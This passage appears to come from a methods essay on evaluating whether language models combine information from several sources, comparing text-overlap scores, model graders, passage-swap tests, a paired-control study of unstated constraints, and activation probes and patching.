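| Lisbon | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| She was born in Lisbon | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The reference sentence with "Oslo" instead of "Lisbon" | 0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

BLEU and ROUGE give the wrong answer the highest score because it shares ten of the reference's eleven words. They work better for long texts, where a summary that leaves out one source will miss many of the reference's words. Even then, a model can score well using a single source. If 60 words of an 80-word reference come from passage A, a model that copies them and uses nothing from passage B recovers 75% of the words.

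Exact match catches the wrong city, so it is the most useful of the three for the lighthouse question, but it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark TriviaQA answers because the same person or place can have several names. Exact match also doesn't show how the model found the answer. A model that reads only passage B and guesses between its two cities will be right half the time.

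### Using a model as the grader

A grading model can accept different wordings and check each claim against the sources. In a typical faithfulness test, it is given the passages and the answer and judges whether the passages support the answer.

A response can be faithful while drawing on only one source. "Varga was born in Lisbon" is faithful to passage B whether or not the model worked out that she designed the Marrick lighthouse. A response that repeats passage A is also faithful, though it doesn't answer the question. In the variant that asks for the country of birth, a strict grader might flag "Portugal", as ReDeEP might, because neither passage mentions it.

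Some graders rate the use of context directly. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies how sensitive graders are to the wording of their instructions, includes an example scale from 1 (ignores or contradicts the context) to 5 (excellent use). The criteria are whether the answer includes relevant information, stays grounded in the context and uses it properly to answer the question. An answer could earn a 5 whether it needed one sentence from the context or three separate passages.

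How well graders agree with people depends on the material. Bouke asked a 14-billion-parameter model whether the sources supported each sentence. The model ranked sentences with an AUC of 0.853 on RAGTruth, where people had marked the unsupported passages, 0.881 on meeting summaries, and 0.714 on RAGBench's short answers. On RAGTruth and the meeting summaries, it did better than every method that measured the effect of removing sources. Human labels are also noisy, as the annotators of TRIVIA+ showed, so even a perfect grader might not reach an AUC of 1.

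Scores from different graders aren't interchangeable. *SCORE* had two models grade the same systems and found GPT-4o more lenient than Qwen3-8B. A study that changes its grader halfway through could therefore report an improvement when the answers are no better.

### Removing, contradicting and replacing passages

Researchers can learn more from a right-or-wrong score by changing the sources. Liu and colleagues asked the same TriviaQA questions under four conditions. They made the false passages by having a language model replace every mention of the answer in copies of the real ones, and they took the irrelevant passages from other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six models they tested.

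| Model | No passage | Correct | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9 | 90.6 | 40.6 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8 | 88.8 | 35.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5 | 81.5 | 30.1 | 29.3 |

Gemma could answer three quarters of the questions without a passage (first column), so a correct answer is weak evidence that it used one.

A false passage lowered every model's accuracy. It is reasonable to infer that Gemma copied the false answers, because an irrelevant passage barely lowered its accuracy. But Qwen did just as badly with an irrelevant passage as with a false one, so its drop alone doesn't show that it followed the false text. Researchers who test models with false passages should include an irrelevant passage as a control and count how often the model gives the false passage's answer, not just how often it is wrong. Even if a model always switched to the false answer,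 that would show only that it selected a source, not that it combined information from different sources.

Benchmarks of context use test different parts of how a model combines information from sources. *CUB* (2025) compares techniques for changing how models use their context. RULER has synthetic search tasks of increasing difficulty, and HELMET adds question answering, document reranking and learning from examples. A high score on a search task shows that a model can find a passage, which is only the first step in answering the lighthouse question.

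Swapping the passages' content is a stronger test, as long as researchers score the versions together. Here is how four strategies do on the four versions of the lighthouse question.

| Strategy | Original | Designers swapped | Birthplaces swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the passages | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Give the first city in passage B | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
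| Always answer "Lisbon" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Add separate votes from A and B | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The last strategy could produce Lisbon-minus-Oslo scores of 1, −1, −1 and −3, since the first and last add up to the same total as the middle two. This model would have an ordinary accuracy of 75%. Testing only the original and one other version would also miss some shortcut. The first-city strategy passes if only the birthplaces are swapped, and the additive strategy passes with either single swap. With different votes, an additive model could get any three of the four versions right, so ruling out additive strategies in general requires testing all four.

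Token-level perplexity can provide another check. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares related sentences and tests whether the difference in perplexity comes from the words that ought to cause it. It often did not, even when the model did well on the benchmark. For the lighthouse passages, this would show whether a swap changes the probability of the city or mainly that of some other word.

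### A study of unstated constraints

Paired scoring can change the results considerably, as Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They studied questions in which a prominent detail suggests one answer but an unstated requirement rules it out, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The model has to supply the requirement from memory, so the task resembles the variant of the lighthouse question that needs both passages and memory.

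Each of the 100 scenarios has a control version in which the requirement doesn't apply and the obvious answer is right. A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every original question right and every control wrong. The last column of the table shows the chance that a model answers both versions of a scenario correctly, calculated by multiplying its accuracy on the two versions of each scenario and averaging the results.

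| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.886 | 0.604 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.725 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.686 | 0.872 | 0.595 |

Llama-4 does fairly well on the original questions alone, beating GPT-OSS-120B by more than ten points, but it falls far behind when both versions are required. Its score of 0.342 is lower than the product of its two averages, 0.792 × 0.505 = 0.400, so it tended to fail the control in the same scenarios where it did well on the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 are almost level on the original questions but 20 points apart on pairs. The data are from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

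Li and colleagues also used the pairs to test four kinds of prompt that are popular remedies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or a list of preconditions. Averaged across ten models, each raised accuracy on the original questions by one to four points, which would have looked like a small improvement in an evaluation without controls. But each also widened the gap between the original and control versions by 42 to 48 points, because the prompts made models mention the requirement whether or not it applied.

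Llama-4's accuracy was 0.926 with a hint, an extra sentence stating the constraint, and 0.632 with a neutral sentence of similar length instead. The researchers treat the difference of 0.294 as the specific benefit of the hint. However, the model scored 0.792 with no extra sentence, so the hint raised accuracy by only 0.134. The other 0.160, more than half of the difference, came from the neutral sentence lowering accuracy. Tests that replace a source with filler can have the same problem, and also reporting the score without any replacement makes it visible.

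Passing both versions doesn't prove joint dependence, because a model could score each fact separately. It could add one point for driving if the trip is long and another if the destination is a car wash, then choose driving if the total is at least one. The paired test is useful because it rules out a fixed habit of choosing the cautious answer, but the lighthouse question rules out more.

The grading is another possible weakness. A single model, Qwen3-32B, judged all the answers, including its own.

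### Comparing output and activation measures

The measures differ in what access they need and what a researcher learns from a failure.

| Measure | Access | Cost per question | What a failure reveals | Link to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | One pass | Some part of the text was hard to predict | Indirect |
| Exact match | Answers | One answer | The answer is wrong | Direct |
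| Model grading | Answers and sources | One answer and a grader | Which claims lack support | Depends on the grader |
| Four-version test | Answers | Four answers | Which swap the model missed | Direct |
| Probe | Activations | One pass, after training | A simple classifier cannot read the information there | Through the labels |
| Activation patching | Editable activations | Several passes for each place tested | The patched activation doesn't control the answer | Through the score it changes |

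Output measures can take a lot of computation. Bouke estimates that the grading model needed 20,376 billion operations per sentence, whereas computing the likelihood gap with a small model needed 429 billion. A purpose-built fact-checker needed only 717 billion and was nearly as accurate as the grader, but it first required training on labelled data. The constraint study's main comparison alone required generating and grading 54,400 answers.

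Activations can reveal differences between models with similar scores. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B answered 76.2% and 76.5% of the original constraint questions correctly, and both improved to about 94% when the prompt stated the constraint. Linear probes distinguished the original questions from the controls with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen and 88.0% in GPT-OSS. Li and colleagues then took the activation at the last token of a prompt that stated the constraint and patched it into the original question. This moved Qwen's answer towards the right option by 6.4 nats but had no effect on GPT-OSS.

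They conclude that GPT-OSS encodes the constraint but doesn't use it in its decision. The outputs alone could not have suggested this difference between encoding and use, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The two versions of a question differ in wording, so the probe may detect the wording instead of the constraint. The researchers also patched only one layer at one token, and they acknowledge that GPT-OSS may use the information elsewhere.

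### Do activations predict errors that outputs miss?

The extra detail in activations doesn't guarantee better predictions. To be useful for predicting which answers are wrong, activations must improve on predictions made from the output probabilities alone. Some earlier results were discouraging. A simple uncertainty measure came close to LUMINA on one dataset, and answer length performed comparably to two activation-based detectors.

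Liu and colleagues provide more favourable evidence. They trained classifiers to predict whether six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters had answered a question correctly, using inputs from the logit lens, including the uncertainty at each layer and the rank of the token that the model eventually chose. On TriviaQA, these classifiers had AUCs between 0.747 and 0.847, compared with 0.512 to 0.783 for asking the models how confident they were. The advantage varied a lot between models, and for Llama 3 8B it was only 0.007 (0.790 compared with 0.783).

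In every model, a classifier that used only the earlier layers had a higher AUC than one that used only the final layer, which produces the output. This suggests that activations contain information beyond what the output shows, but the final-layer classifier received only a few summary numbers from one layer, while the other received the same kinds of numbers from dozens. When a model always writes its top-ranked token, that token's rank at the final layer is always 1, so it carries no information. A fairer baseline would include the probabilities of several leading tokens, or check whether repeated answers agree. The most informative individual features also came from the final layer.

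ReDeEP's knowledge score reached AUCs of 0.715 to 0.768 on TriviaQA but only 0.537 to 0.555 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The researchers expected heavier use of stored knowledge to go with more confident answers, whereas ReDeEP treats heavier use as a sign of hallucination. A classifier can learn either relationship from the labels, so its success doesn't show which interpretation is right.

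They also combined ReDeEP's two scores to judge passages, and compared this with the probability that the model assigned to the known right answer. Averaged over four models, the combined score ranked a correct passage above a false one in 79.2% of cases, and the answer's probability did so in 84.8%. The combined score did better at ranking correct passages above irrelevant ones, with 84.3% against 76.6%. It may have had an easier task there, since it partly measures how closely the response resembles the passage. The combined score also has the practical advantage of not needing the right answer.

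Researchers should combine the two kinds of measure to test whether one adds value to the other. Bouke did this by adding the likelihood-based scores to existing detectors and comparing the results with those from adding only perplexity and length. The scores raised the AUC of four weaker detectors by 0.03 to 0.07 but didn't improve the two strongest. The same procedure would work for activations, with output probabilities, answer length and agreement between repeated answers as the baseline.

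The prediction target would also have to change, because the classifiers in *LLM Microscope* predicted errors on questions without any passage and so mostly detected gaps in a model's knowledge. To study integration, researchers could take lighthouse questions that a model answers correctly in the original version, record its activations and output probabilities, and then ask the other three versions. Some correct answers will come from combining the passages and others from shortcuts that happened to work. If activations from the first run predict which answers came from combining the passages better than the output probabilities do, they carry information about integration that the answer does not.
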